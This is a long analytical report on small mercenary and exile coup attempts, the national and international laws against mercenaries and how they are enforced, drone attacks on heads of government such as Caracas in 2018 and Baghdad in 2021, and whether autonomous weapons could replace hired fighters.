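Seven cases are too few to establish a reliable rule. They also exclude plots that collapsed quietly, which probably makes small bands look more successful than they are.

Invented plots distort the record in the other direction. Powell and Thyne excluded 167 events that appeared on earlier lists because nobody had openly challenged the ruler; most were plots or rumours. They could not confirm that another 171 had happened. They point out that governments may fabricate or exaggerate plots to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, and it remains unclear whether they would have attempted a coup.

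The size of the force is uncertain even for well-known attacks. To get soldiers to surrender, plotters may exaggerate their numbers at first, as the Seychelles communiqués probably did. After winning, they may understate their numbers to seem braver. GrenadaRevo, which is sympathetic to the revolution, reports that fewer than 50 people overpowered more than 200 soldiers, at least twice the garrison size that Caribbean Beat gives. People also misremember numbers. Mattson later recalled that 40 or 50 mercenaries had entered the Seychelles ahead of Hoare in 1981, but the UN commission found nine.

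Secret sponsors make it still harder to tell how many men a coup required. Martin Dolinschek, the intelligence officer who helped Hoare, told the UN commission that 60 to 70 soldiers and police were to fly in from Kenya after the coup. The mercenaries would leave on the same aircraft, so that Africans would appear to have installed the new government. Kenya denied any part in the plot. If Dolinschek was right, Hoare's fifty or so men were less than half the force the plan required.

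The same doubt applies to the 1977 coup. University of Central Arkansas' *Seychelles (1976-present)* lists 12 Tanzanian military trainers who arrived from 22 June, more than two weeks after René took power. Mattson remembered a battalion arriving within days of the coup and setting up camp near the airport. He may have confused the first trainers with troops who came later, but he lived on the island until August 1978 and is unlikely to have imagined the camp. A few dozen men had taken the Seychelles, but René evidently thought he needed more to keep it.

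## Laws against mercenaries and how they have been enforced

Courts in South Africa and the Seychelles convicted almost everyone they tried over Mike Hoare's 1981 attack. The charges included hijacking, treason and importing arms, but none was for being a mercenary. Governments had been writing rules against mercenaries for several years by then, but none covered Hoare.

The rules against mercenaries grew out of the war in Angola. In June 1976 the new Angolan government tried 13 captured foreign mercenaries, most of them British, and executed four. No treaty dealt with mercenaries at the time, but just over a year later there were two, one for wars between states and one for Africa.

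### Article 47 and its six tests

Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined, says that a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. A country that captures an enemy soldier cannot prosecute him just for having fought, but it can prosecute a mercenary for this. The Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that Article 47 does not itself make being a mercenary a crime. Even a mercenary must have a trial before he is punished.

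*A. Art. 47 of Protocol I*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out six tests, and a person must meet all of them to count as a mercenary. Hoare led a hired force and expected to be paid very well, so he should be easy to classify as a mercenary.

| Test | Hoare in 1981 |
|---|---|
| (a) Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict | Doubtful: exiles wanted a coup, and there was no fighting until his own men opened fire |
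| (b) He took a direct part in the hostilities | Met |
| (c) He fought essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict promised him much more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank | Doubtful: he was to get 100,000 rand, but from exiles who had no army to compare him with |
| (d) He was neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controlled | Depends on who the parties were |
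| (e) He did not belong to the armed forces of a party | Met |
| (f) No outside state had sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Met |

Article 47 would have been hard to apply to Hoare even if South Africa and Seychelles had joined the protocol by 1981, which neither had. The article covers only international conflicts, so it would not have applied if he was working for the exiles alone. If South Africa was behind him, there may have been an international conflict, but South Africa would then have been a party to it, and Hoare lived there, so he would not have met test (d). The part-time soldiers he recruited from 2 Reconnaissance Commando could also have relied on test (e) to avoid being classed as mercenaries.

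Article 47's motive requirement, test (c), is hard to prove against anyone who can claim to be fighting for a cause. A British government committee under Lord Diplock warned in 1976 that a definition based on motive would be unworkable, and the historian Geoffrey Best joked about how easily a mercenary could escape the definition in Article 47.

A narrow definition has some merit, though, because a looser one would make it easier to justify punishing foreign soldiers as mercenaries. In June 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death as mercenaries. All three had been serving in Ukraine's armed forces, so test (e) plainly excluded them from the definition. They went home in a prisoner exchange that September.

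### What the two conventions add

The Organization of African Unity (1977) concluded its convention in Libreville, Gabon, less than six months after the Cotonou raiders changed aircraft in that country. The convention keeps most of the Article 47 tests but drops the comparison with soldiers' pay. Its main addition is a crime of mercenarism, which an individual, group or state can commit. The crime covers sheltering, financing, equipping or training bands of mercenaries, or letting them pass through one's territory, with the aim of using armed violence against another state's stability or territorial integrity. According to Benin, Gabon's president had done several of these things. Members must punish the crime as severely as their law allows, including by death.

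The convention still leaves two large gaps. Its crime requires "mercenaries", defined as people recruited for an armed conflict, but a coup may succeed without an armed conflict. It also lets a government hire foreigners to fight its own rebels, so Ahmed Abdallah's guard in the Comoros would not have breached it merely by keeping him in office.

The Seychelles joined the OAU's convention against mercenaries on 15 October 1979, according to AfricanLII, an online library of African law. But the treaty did not take effect until 22 April 1985, more than three years after Hoare's attack, according to the ICRC's *OAU Convention for the Elimination of Mercenarism in Africa*. The African Court's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the OAU Convention* (2017) shows that roughly thirty of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it by June 2017. Angola had signed in 1979 but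 had not ratified.

The United Nations' *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* (1989) directly addresses coups. In addition to its definition of a mercenary in armed conflict, it has a second definition for "any other situation", which covers someone specially recruited for a concerted act of violence aimed at overthrowing a government or undermining a state's constitutional order or territorial integrity. The person must be motivated essentially by significant private gain and have been paid or promised payment. They must not be a national or resident of the target state or a member of its armed forces, and no state may have sent them on official duty.

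Hoare would probably have met this definition, because it applies whether or not there was a war and regardless of which states were parties to it. His only real defence would have been his motive. Others would still fall outside the definition. The Gambians who attacked State House in 2014 were mostly unpaid and were attacking their own country. The Venezuelan deserters of 2020 were also nationals of the country they attacked, though the two Americans captured with them were not. Denard's officers in 1989 lived in the Comoros and served in the president's guard.

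The convention also makes it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and a party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors. This rule could have denied many plotters the refuges they relied on if the states that sheltered them had joined. The United Nations status list shows 37 parties, fewer than a fifth of UN member states. It is unclear whether that count includes Côte d'Ivoire, whose accession the UN received on 2 January 2025. Most parties are states that fear mercenaries, including the Seychelles and the Maldives, which joined early. The states with veterans, money and aircraft to offer have largely stayed out. Neither South Africa nor any permanent member of the Security Council is a party, and Morocco, where the Cotonou raiders trained, signed in 1990 but has not ratified.

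Even after a state joins a treaty against mercenaries, a prosecutor usually needs a domestic statute. *Crime of Mercenarism*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on African criminal law, criticizes the lack of national and regional measures in Africa. A 2014 African Union protocol would let a continental court try mercenarism, but the protocol is not in force.

### South Africa's act of 1998

South Africa passed a stricter law than any treaty required. Its Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act bans mercenary activity, which it defines as taking part directly in an armed conflict as a combatant for private gain. The definition does not depend on a person's nationality or on how their pay compares with a soldier's. The act also makes it a crime to recruit, train or finance for that purpose.

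The act also regulates a much wider range of work, which it calls foreign military assistance. This includes advice, training, logistics, guarding property in a war zone and any action aimed at overthrowing a government. Anyone who wants to offer such services needs permission from the defence minister, who acts on the advice of a cabinet-level arms control committee. The permission requirement therefore covers coups, but the minister must refuse anything that would breach international law or contribute to regional instability. The act applies to conduct abroad.

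Its best-known defendant was Mark Thatcher, who had helped pay for a helicopter for Simon Mann's 2004 plot. Police arrested him in Cape Town that August. In January 2005 he pleaded guilty under a plea bargain, admitting that he had come to suspect the helicopter might be for mercenary activity but went ahead anyway. He paid a fine of 3 million rand, about $500,000, and received a four-year suspended sentence. The prosecution did not have to show that he knew of a coup, which is a large advantage when defendants say they were told the venture was a mine or an air ambulance.

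Sixty-nine of the men arrested in Harare tried to use the act in their favour. In *Kaunda*, they asked the Constitutional Court to make the government seek their return from Zimbabwe, arguing among other things that South Africa could try them itself. They feared that Zimbabwe would send them to Equatorial Guinea, where they might face an unfair trial and execution. The court ruled in August 2004 that citizens have no enforceable right to diplomatic protection. They may ask for it, and the government must consider the request properly, but the government largely decides how to respond. The court also left the decision to prosecute with the prosecutors. Two judges would have declared that the government had a duty to act.

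South Africa later prosecuted some of them. A few pleaded guilty, but in 2007 a Pretoria magistrate acquitted eight others. The defence had argued that the South African authorities knew about the operation and had tacitly approved it.

By then Parliament had passed a replacement, the Prohibition of Mercenary Activities and Regulation of Certain Activities in Country of Armed Conflict Act of 2006. It expressly covers coups, uprisings and rebellions, and would restrict South Africans serving in foreign armies, which worried Britain because hundreds of them were in the British army. President Thabo Mbeki signed it in November 2007, but it takes effect only on a date proclaimed by the president, and none appears to have been proclaimed. The 1998 act therefore remains the law.

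Enforcement has been patchy since. When South African contractors went to Nigeria in 2015 to help fight the jihadist group Boko Haram, South Africa's defence minister called them mercenaries and said they should be arrested on their return, but none were convicted.

### The US Neutrality Act and France's law of 2003

The United States relies on a much older law, the Neutrality Act of 1794, which makes it a crime to start, finance or join a military expedition from American soil against a country with which the United States is at peace. The act applies regardless of who the attackers are or why they are going, so it covered both the Gambian volunteers and the investors in the Haiti plot.

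The US Neutrality Act can stop an expedition before it leaves. In April 1981, federal agents arrested ten men near New Orleans who were about to sail to Dominica, a small Caribbean island, to overthrow its government. The boat's captain had reported them. Seven pleaded guilty under the act, and a jury convicted two more. The ringleader, Michael Perdue, was sentenced to three years, the most the act allows.

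Prosecutors who want longer sentences have to use other laws. In November 2026 a jury convicted Christian Sanon of an "expedition against a friendly nation", which Newsroom America's *Federal Jury in Miami Convicts Fifth Defendant in Assassination of Haitian President* (2026) lists as one of eight counts. The possible life sentence comes from the counts of conspiring to kill and kidnap abroad and supporting that conspiracy. The long sentences in the Haiti cases depend on those laws and on the president's death.

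France had no specific offence of mercenary activity when it tried Denard, so it charged him with criminal conspiracy. A law of April 2003 created one. It uses the UN convention's second definition, although France has not joined the convention, and sets a maximum of five years in prison for taking part and seven for organising. It applies to French citizens and residents wherever they act. Prosecutors have seldom used it, and it could not be applied in the last of the Comoros trials because that coup took place in 1995.

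### The Gonâve Island indictment

A Texas case tests how early in a plot the law can intervene. On 20 November 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Gavin Weisenburg, 21, and Tanner Thomas, 20, over an alleged plan to seize Gonâve, a Haitian island of about 87,000 people. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Texas, they conspired between August 2024 and July 2025 to lead an armed force there, kill the island's men and enslave its women and children. The Republic's *Federal prosecutors say 2 Texas men made plans to take over* reports that they allegedly planned to recruit homeless people and buy a sailboat. *Texas men indicted in plot to take over Haitian island* (Wright, 2025) quotes the indictment's allegation that they did research and reconnaissance and sought training.

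The main charge is conspiracy to murder, maim or kidnap in a foreign country, and there is a separate charge of producing child pornography. Lawyers for both men said they would plead not guilty. "They never tried to do any of this," Thomas's lawyer said. He doubted that prosecutors could prove they had really meant to.

Conspiracy law requires a real agreement and some step towards carrying it out, but the plan need not be feasible. This plan had almost no chance by any of the measures used for the other cases. A jury would have to decide whether the two men were serious. No verdict or sentence had become public by early December 2026.

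### Colombia and the private companies

Colombia has become a leading supplier of hired soldiers, so its decision on the UN convention matters more than most countries'. The Congreso de Colombia's *Ley No. 2569 del 17 de marzo de 2026* (2026) approves the convention, but Colombia cannot join until the Constitutional Court has approved the law. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries (2026), which was visiting Colombia when the president signed the law, welcomed it and urged the court to speed up its review. There is no sign yet of a ruling.

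Meanwhile, Colombia's migration agency began a campaign in July to keep former soldiers from signing up for conflict zones, according to El Universal's *Refuerzan medidas para frenar vinculación de exmilitares al mercenarismo* (2026). El Espectador's *Gobierno solicitó a Rusia y Ucrania detener el reclutamiento de colombianos* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry asked Russia and Ukraine in September to stop enlisting Colombians. A diplomatic request makes sense because the convention would not help much with this recruitment. A Colombian who enlists in Ukraine's army belongs to the armed forces of a party to the war, so the convention does not count him as a mercenary. It would fit a future group like the one sent to Haiti much better, at least for the men who knew what the job was.

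Private military and security companies pose a different problem because most of what they sell is lawful. In 2008, 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, which collects existing legal duties and good practices but creates no new obligations. Since 2017, a working group of the UN Human Rights Council has been drafting an international framework for these companies. States disagree about whether it should be binding, and no treaty has resulted.

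### Whether the laws deter anyone

Nearly all the convictions in these cases came from national courts, usually for ordinary crimes such as hijacking, arms offences and conspiracy. Few if any countries appear to have convicted a coup plotter because the UN convention obliged them to act. Home-country sentences were often light, including those for Thatcher, Denard, most of Hoare's men and the Gambians. Sponsors fared even better. Martin Dolinschek, whom the Seychelles imprisoned, seems to be the only serving official of a sponsoring state to have gone to prison for one of these attempts.

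However, the number of convictions may understate the law's effect, because a bank that refuses a transfer, an airline that turns down a charter or a veteran who decides to stay at home leaves no court record. Conviction can also have consequences beyond the sentence. The United States refused Thatcher a visa after his plea, although his family was living in Texas. The 20-year term for a Florida financier in the Haiti plot, reported in *Coral Springs Man Sentenced 20 Years in Haiti Assassination Plot* (2026), should worry anyone asked to handle money for a future plot.

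Direct evidence of this kind of deterrence is thin. Executive Outcomes, the South African company where Mann had worked, closed at about the time the 1998 act took effect, but it was also losing its main contracts. The known plotters had little trouble with suppliers. Hoare found a travel agent, Mann found an aircraft, and the Gambians found American gun dealers. But plots that got far enough to be noticed would involve few refusals even if suppliers often refused.

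The cases suggest that the threat of prison deterred plotters less than it should have partly because some expected official protection. Denard counted on the French intelligence services, Mann apparently read South Africa's silence as consent, and Cherno Njie and Jordan Goudreau both said they had believed the US government supported them. Courts have sometimes been lenient on such grounds, as when French judges cited the intelligence services' knowledge in sparing Denard prison.

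More recently, governments and the UN have sanctioned the businesses involved, but this has not stopped the trade either. García (2026), in *Un coronel (r) es quien envía soldados colombianos como mercenarios*, reported in June that a retired Colombian colonel's company, already under US and UN sanctions, was recruiting former soldiers for the war in Sudan at up to 10 million pesos (roughly $3,000) a month.

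## Drone attacks on heads of government: Caracas in 2018 and Baghdad in 2021

Small drones let attackers strike from a distance, whereas the men who killed Jovenel Moïse had to get into his bedroom. On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking at a parade. In November 2021, another drone hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Both leaders were unhurt.

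### Two explosions in Caracas

Maduro was addressing the National Guard on Avenida Bolívar, one of the capital's main streets, in a speech broadcast live on television. At about 5.40 p.m. a drone exploded in the air near soldiers standing in formation, injuring seven of them. Roughly 14 seconds later a second drone crashed into an apartment building about 400 metres from the stage.

Bodyguards covered Maduro with shields, and viewers saw hundreds of soldiers run. A minister later said the troops had kept their ranks. Maduro said he had first taken the noise for fireworks. "That drone came after me," he says in the Associated Press's *Venezuela's Maduro* (2018).

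Many people doubted that there had been any drones. Anonymous firefighters said that a gas cylinder had exploded in the apartment building, and a senior firefighter told Argus, an energy news service, much the same. But some neighbours rejected this account and described a drone to reporters who toured the area the next day, according to Caracas Chronicles' *A Couple of Drones* (2018).

The investigative website Bellingcat settled most of the argument with amateur video. According to UAS Vision's summary, one clip showed a drone falling beside the building that then caught fire, and another showed a drone exploding in mid-air. Bellingcat matched the second clip to footage of the speech. It concluded that two armed drones had probably attacked the parade. DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro* also quotes Bellingcat as saying it was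 "not possible to accurately attribute" the attack.

Some of Maduro's opponents accepted that there had been drones but thought the government had sent them. The opposition leader Juan Guaidó suspected this, and John Bolton, the US national security adviser, raised the possibility the next morning. David Smilde, an analyst at the Washington Office on Latin America, thought the attack was too amateurish to look staged (WOLA 2018). American officials briefed on the intelligence later told CNN (2019) that they thought it was a real attack that had gone wrong. They were probably right, since a government staging an attack to look strong would be unlikely to show its soldiers running away on live television.

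### Too many people claimed the attack

A group calling itself "Soldiers in T-shirts" claimed responsibility, and a journalist in Miami read out a statement from another group, Operation Phoenix. Univision reported that Salvatore Lucchese, a former municipal police chief, had told Reuters he helped organise the operation. Lucchese then wrote that he had done nothing.

The best-supported claim of responsibility came seven months later from an anonymous man who told CNN that he had organised the attack with army defectors and others. He supplied videos of the group's preparations in Colombia, and the Venezuelan interior minister's account confirmed parts of his story. He said that equipment blocking radio signals around the president had foiled the attack. The government said the same, and the two sides had little reason to agree unless it was true.

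According to the Star Tribune, a separate group of military dissidents said that in Bogotá in April 2018, a mostly civilian group had shown them videos of armed drones and proposed joining forces. The dissidents refused because they found the civilians unprofessional and wanted to put Maduro on trial rather than kill him. One of them believed that these civilians had carried out the attack. The two accounts disagree about how many of the attackers were soldiers, but both describe a small group of Maduro's opponents who prepared in Colombia.

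Neither account supports Maduro's claim that the Colombian government was behind the attack. The anonymous organiser said Colombia was not involved. He also said American officials had met him three times afterwards and taken notes, but CNN found no proof of the meetings.

### The trials in Venezuela

The authorities announced suspects within hours. DroneLife (2018) quoted Phil Gunson of the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, as saying that the investigators would "begin with the conclusions and work backwards". The government accused the opposition politicians Julio Borges, who was in Colombia, and Juan Requesens, whom its agents arrested. It then broadcast a video of Requesens saying that he had helped one of the suspects cross the border.

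UN Human Rights Council investigators (2020) reported an allegation that intelligence officers had drugged Requesens to get this statement. A former head of the intelligence service later confirmed to them that the service used this tactic. Another opposition politician held over the attack, Fernando Albán, died in custody in October 2018. Officials called it suicide, but the investigators said the forensic information raised doubts.

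On 4 August 2022, exactly four years after the attack, a court convicted 17 people. Twelve received the maximum of 30 years for crimes including treason and murder, although nobody had died, Sequera (2022) reported in *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to 8 years in prison*. Requesens got eight years for conspiracy, and a National Guard general got 16. A lawyer for Foro Penal, which defends political prisoners, called the convicted "scapegoats" in Briefly News' *Up to 30 years in jail for ex-MP, 16 others*. That December, a court sentenced three more people to 30 years, according to The Malaysian Insight's *3 get 30 years’ jail for drone attack on Venezuelan leader*.

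The evidence against some of the 20 was very weak. Police stopped Emirlendris Benítez and her husband at a checkpoint the day after the attack and accused them of giving suspects a taxi ride. She was four months pregnant and lost the pregnancy after agents beat and suffocated her. María Auxiliadora Delgado went to prison because her brother was accused of paying for the attack, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What We Know About the Venezuelan Prisoners Being Released* (2026). Both women had 30-year sentences when Venezuela's interim government released them on 14 August 2026, and Benítez left prison in a wheelchair.

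Some of the convicted may have taken part. But courts that accepted cases like these cannot be relied on to say who did.

### The strike on al-Kadhimi's house

Parties linked to Iran-backed militias lost seats in Iraq's October 2021 parliamentary election and refused to accept the result. On 5 November their supporters clashed with security forces at the edge of the Green Zone, Baghdad's fortified government district, and two people died.

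Early on 7 November, drones attacked al-Kadhimi's residence inside the Green Zone. The military first reported one drone, while officials told the Associated Press there had been two (Michigan Public, 2021). The interior ministry then gave a count of three, which most later accounts follow, and security forces shot down two of them, according to DW's *Iraqi prime minister survives assassination attempt*. The third wounded six or seven guards. Photographs in The New Arab's *Iraqi ministry says three drones used in assassination attempt on Kadhimi* show damage to the stairs and a doorway.

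Al-Kadhimi soon appeared on video chairing a meeting of security commanders. He said that he knew the attackers well and would expose them.

Nobody claimed responsibility for the Baghdad attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led American forces in the region, blamed groups linked to Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack*. A security official from Kataib Hezbollah, one of the main militias, dismissed the idea that Iraqi groups were responsible. Astro Awani's *Iraqi PM decries 'cowardly' attack on his home by drones carrying explosives* (2021) reported that several Iran-aligned parties with armed wings condemned the attack and called for an investigation.

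The militias are still the most likely suspects. They had just lost an election and seen two protesters die, and they had used drones against American forces in Iraq that year. But it is not publicly known which group launched the drones or whether Iran approved. It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to kill al-Kadhimi or only to frighten him. By staying silent, the attackers avoided having to admit failure.

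Al-Kadhimi stayed in office for almost a year after the attack. In October 2022 parliament replaced him with Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, the candidate of an alliance that included the main Iran-aligned parties. Those parties got a prime minister they preferred through bargaining, after the largest party had withdrawn its members from parliament.

### What drones changed

A drone attack puts fewer attackers in danger than a ground assault. Three of the eight men who attacked the Gambian president's residence in 2014 died there, whereas no attacker is known to have died in Caracas or Baghdad. A drone attack also involves fewer recruits who might reveal the plot, and none of them has to be willing to fight past the guards.

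The Caracas group still had to keep its plans secret and get its equipment from Colombia into Venezuela. It told other dissidents about the plans months in advance, and a government informer among them could have ended the plot.

More importantly, attackers who use drones leave less evidence behind than mercenaries who attack in person. Benin was able to publish Bob Denard's contract and payroll, and the Seychelles put Mike Hoare's men on trial. In Haiti, the police captured most of the gunmen within days. If only a wrecked drone is left, investigators have no attacker to question, and the drone may have come from an ordinary shop.

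Anonymity helps the sponsors of a drone attack, but it can also help the government under attack. Because little evidence pointed to a particular culprit, Maduro could accuse almost anyone, and he used the attack to jail opponents. Anonymity protected the real organisers at the expense of people like Benítez.

### No one to take over

Neither attack came with a force able to seize the government. In Caracas, the National Guard broke ranks on camera and the government looked weaker than it had for years, but no troops were waiting to take the palace or the television station. Maduro said the attackers had planned a transitional government, but if they had, its members did nothing that day to install it.

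Killing Maduro would probably have put his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge, as his capture by American forces did in January 2026. Drones were only part of the air cover for that raid, Airwars reported, and soldiers still had to land and take him.

In Baghdad, the attackers' political allies already had seats in parliament and armed men in the capital, so they would have been better placed than the Caracas plotters to exploit al-Kadhimi's death. But they would still have needed other parties to agree on a successor, which would have been harder if they were openly linked to his murder.

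### Later attacks

Attackers have since used drones against at least two other leaders. In October 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, launched three drones at Israel, one of which hit the private home of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was not there. In August 2026 two drones hit the office of Masrour Barzani, prime minister of the self-governing region of Iraqi Kurdistan, and the home of another official, according to Al Bawaba's *Iran targets Kurdistan PM with drone attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Kurdistan Regional Government PM office attacked by suspected Iranian drone* quotes a statement that the drones came from Iran and caused no casualties.

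| Date | Leader | Likely attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2018 | Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | Exiles and army defectors | Unhurt; seven soldiers injured |
| 7 November 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, Iraq | An Iran-backed militia | Unhurt; six or seven guards injured |
| 19 October 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | Hezbollah | Not at home; no injuries |
| August 2026 | Masrour Barzani, Iraqi Kurdistan | Iran | No casualties |

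Other cases are too doubtful to include. Russia accused Ukraine of trying to kill Vladimir Putin with drones at the Kremlin in May 2023 and of attacking one of his country residences in December 2025. Ukraine denied both accusations. In November 2026 Israel reportedly warned the United States of an Iranian plan to attack President Donald Trump and senior officials with drones (UG Diplomat, *Israel Alerts US to Alleged Drone Plot Targeting Trump and Senior Officials*, 2026). The Cypriot journalist Afxentiou wrote in *Στο στόχαστρο του Ιράν ο Τραμπ* (2026) that American security services were reportedly on heightened alert. Neither Israel nor the United States has published evidence of such a plan.

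### How states protect their leaders

Colombia reacted to the Caracas attack within two days by banning drones around its new president's inauguration. A ban lets guards treat any drone they see as a threat, though it will not stop an assassin. In October 2018 the US Congress gave the departments that include the Secret Service and the FBI the legal power to track and disable threatening drones, which it had been considering before the attack.

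Guards can jam drones, as Maduro's apparently did, or shoot them down, as al-Kadhimi's did. The simplest protection is to keep a leader's movements secret and hold events indoors, but a politician who always does this loses much of his contact with the public.

Drone-detection equipment also has to be working when needed. In July 2024 a gunman flew a drone near the site of a Trump campaign rally in Pennsylvania about two hours before he opened fire. The Secret Service's drone-detection system was not running during the flight. The gunman used the drone only to look at the site, and wounded Trump with a rifle.

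### Whether leaders have become easier to kill

After the Caracas attack, Ax (2018) reported in *Apparent Attack in Venezuela Highlights Risk of Drone Strikes* that security experts had long worried about militants using commercial drones, which were becoming cheaper and easier to buy. Bergen and Salyk-Virk (2018) asked in *Attack of the Assassin Drones* whether a drone assassination could work.

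No small drone is publicly known to have killed a head of government. Attackers using older methods have come closer. Gunmen killed Moïse in 2021, and a man with a pistol seriously wounded Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, in May 2024.

Four failures are too few to show that drones are less dangerous than guns. A method that killed its target one time in five would still fail four times in a row about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and one that worked half the time would fail four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The failures are still evidence against the idea that drones are almost certain to kill a leader.

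Drones could also increase the number of leaders killed without being very reliable. If they tripled the number of attempts and each attempt was half as likely to succeed, 50% more leaders would die. There is little sign of such a surge among small groups. Of the four attacks, only the one in Caracas clearly came from a small band. Hezbollah and Iran were at war, or close to it, with the people they attacked, and Iraq's militias were large organisations with seats in parliament.

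A large American military drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport in January 2020. South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) describes the killing of Iran's leader and the capture of Maduro as part of "a new paradigm in international relations". These operations depended on a state's intelligence and weapons, which no band of exiles has, so they are poor evidence of what cheap drones can do.

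The four leaders in the table were also better protected than most. All had professional bodyguards, and Maduro, al-Kadhimi and Netanyahu had defences that could jam or shoot down drones. Many weak states have nothing comparable, so their leaders may be more exposed than these failures suggest. But few outsiders have tried to kill the leader of a micro-state by any method. The bands that attacked the Comoros, the Seychelles and the Maldives wanted to govern them or install someone who would, and a drone, whether piloted or autonomous, could not have done that for them.

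## Whether autonomous weapons could replace hired fighters

Besides attacking the leader, hired fighters in a coup have to reach the country, beat the guards, hold buildings, take prisoners, keep order in the streets and protect the new ruler. Somebody also has to persuade soldiers and officials to obey him. Machines already do some of this work in Ukraine. If they could do most of it, a sponsor would need far fewer men, and the failures of Mike Hoare and Simon Mann would be a poor guide to what a small group could do in future.

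### Remote control, automated guidance and full autonomy

News reports call almost any uncrewed military machine a robot, but these machines differ widely in how much human control they need. Under remote control, an operator steers the machine and fires its weapon by radio, satellite or cable. With automated guidance, the operator chooses the target and software handles some of the remaining tasks, such as following the target or steering the final approach. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

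Most of the machines in Ukraine belong to the first two groups. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. Automated guidance has spread since then, but in April 2026 a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard still called it "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, meaning help with particular jobs such as tracking or navigation. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

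Fully autonomous weapons are rare but probably exist. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though it is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

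Coup plotters who use remote-controlled weapons depend on operators, who can refuse an order or inform on the plot. Autonomous weapons would reduce that dependence, though someone would still have to switch them on.

### What machines do now

In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos crossed the water to raid the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. Ukraine attacked the spit again in July 2026 without landing any soldiers. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that an uncrewed boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore, where the robot fired on targets. The soldiers who ran the mission thought it was probably the first of its kind. It resembles the start of Bob Denard's landings in the Comoros, but the spit is only a few kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory and the robot had an army behind it. Denard's men landed without that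 support and still had to find the president.

Machines come closest to replacing hired fighters in overcoming guards. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a former Ukrainian defence minister's estimate that drones make about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. In April 2026 Zelenskyy said that a Ukrainian brigade had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the defenders had surrendered.

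Later attempts had mixed results. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation in which robots broke into enemy lines and cleared the way for infantry. But Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent forward without soldiers (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026). The guards at a weak state's palace would be far less prepared than Russian front-line troops, so these results may understate what machines could do against them.

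**Occupying buildings.** In late 2025, a single Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* notes that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or more than 20 times, and that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground in towns. After an all-robot attack that Zelenskyy praised, infantry moved in to occupy the position, according to Newswav's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*.

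Plotters also have to use the buildings they take, whereas a trench only has to be kept from the enemy. Someone has to get a radio station's transmitter working and read the announcement, and clerks have to come to work at the ministries in the morning.

Machines could help look for someone like President Gayoom, whom the attackers in the Maldives never found, but people would still have to search the houses, hold him and get him to sign a resignation. Soldiers do surrender to machines. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes a Russian prisoner who said that he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. But people took him into custody, and he wanted to be found, unlike a president in hiding.

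The war in Ukraine offers little evidence on whether robots could police a town, because the robots there work mostly where civilians have left. Police forces elsewhere use drones to watch crowds and remote-controlled robots to handle bombs, but officers still make the arrests. With drones, a few people could watch many streets, but deciding how to respond to what they see is harder. In the first days of a new government, someone has to make hundreds of small decisions, such as whom to let through a roadblock, and shooting the wrong person can turn a passive town against the government.

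**Protecting the new ruler.** Machines are already useful against attacks from outside. Ukraine is testing gun turrets that use AI to defend against drones, according to Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine writing for the Modern War Institute. Machines would be less useful against the people around a ruler, such as the guards who locked up Niger's president in 2023. A machine has no grievances, but a disloyal operator could still use it against the ruler.

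Autonomous weapons do not directly persuade people to obey the plotters. They might help indirectly, since soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, and a convincing show of force could change what they expect. But plotters usually want part of the army to join them, and a weapon that targets everyone in uniform would kill the soldiers they hope to recruit. Officials also need to know whose orders to follow. In Haiti, the hired men killed the president, but the police ignored the judge who was meant to replace him.

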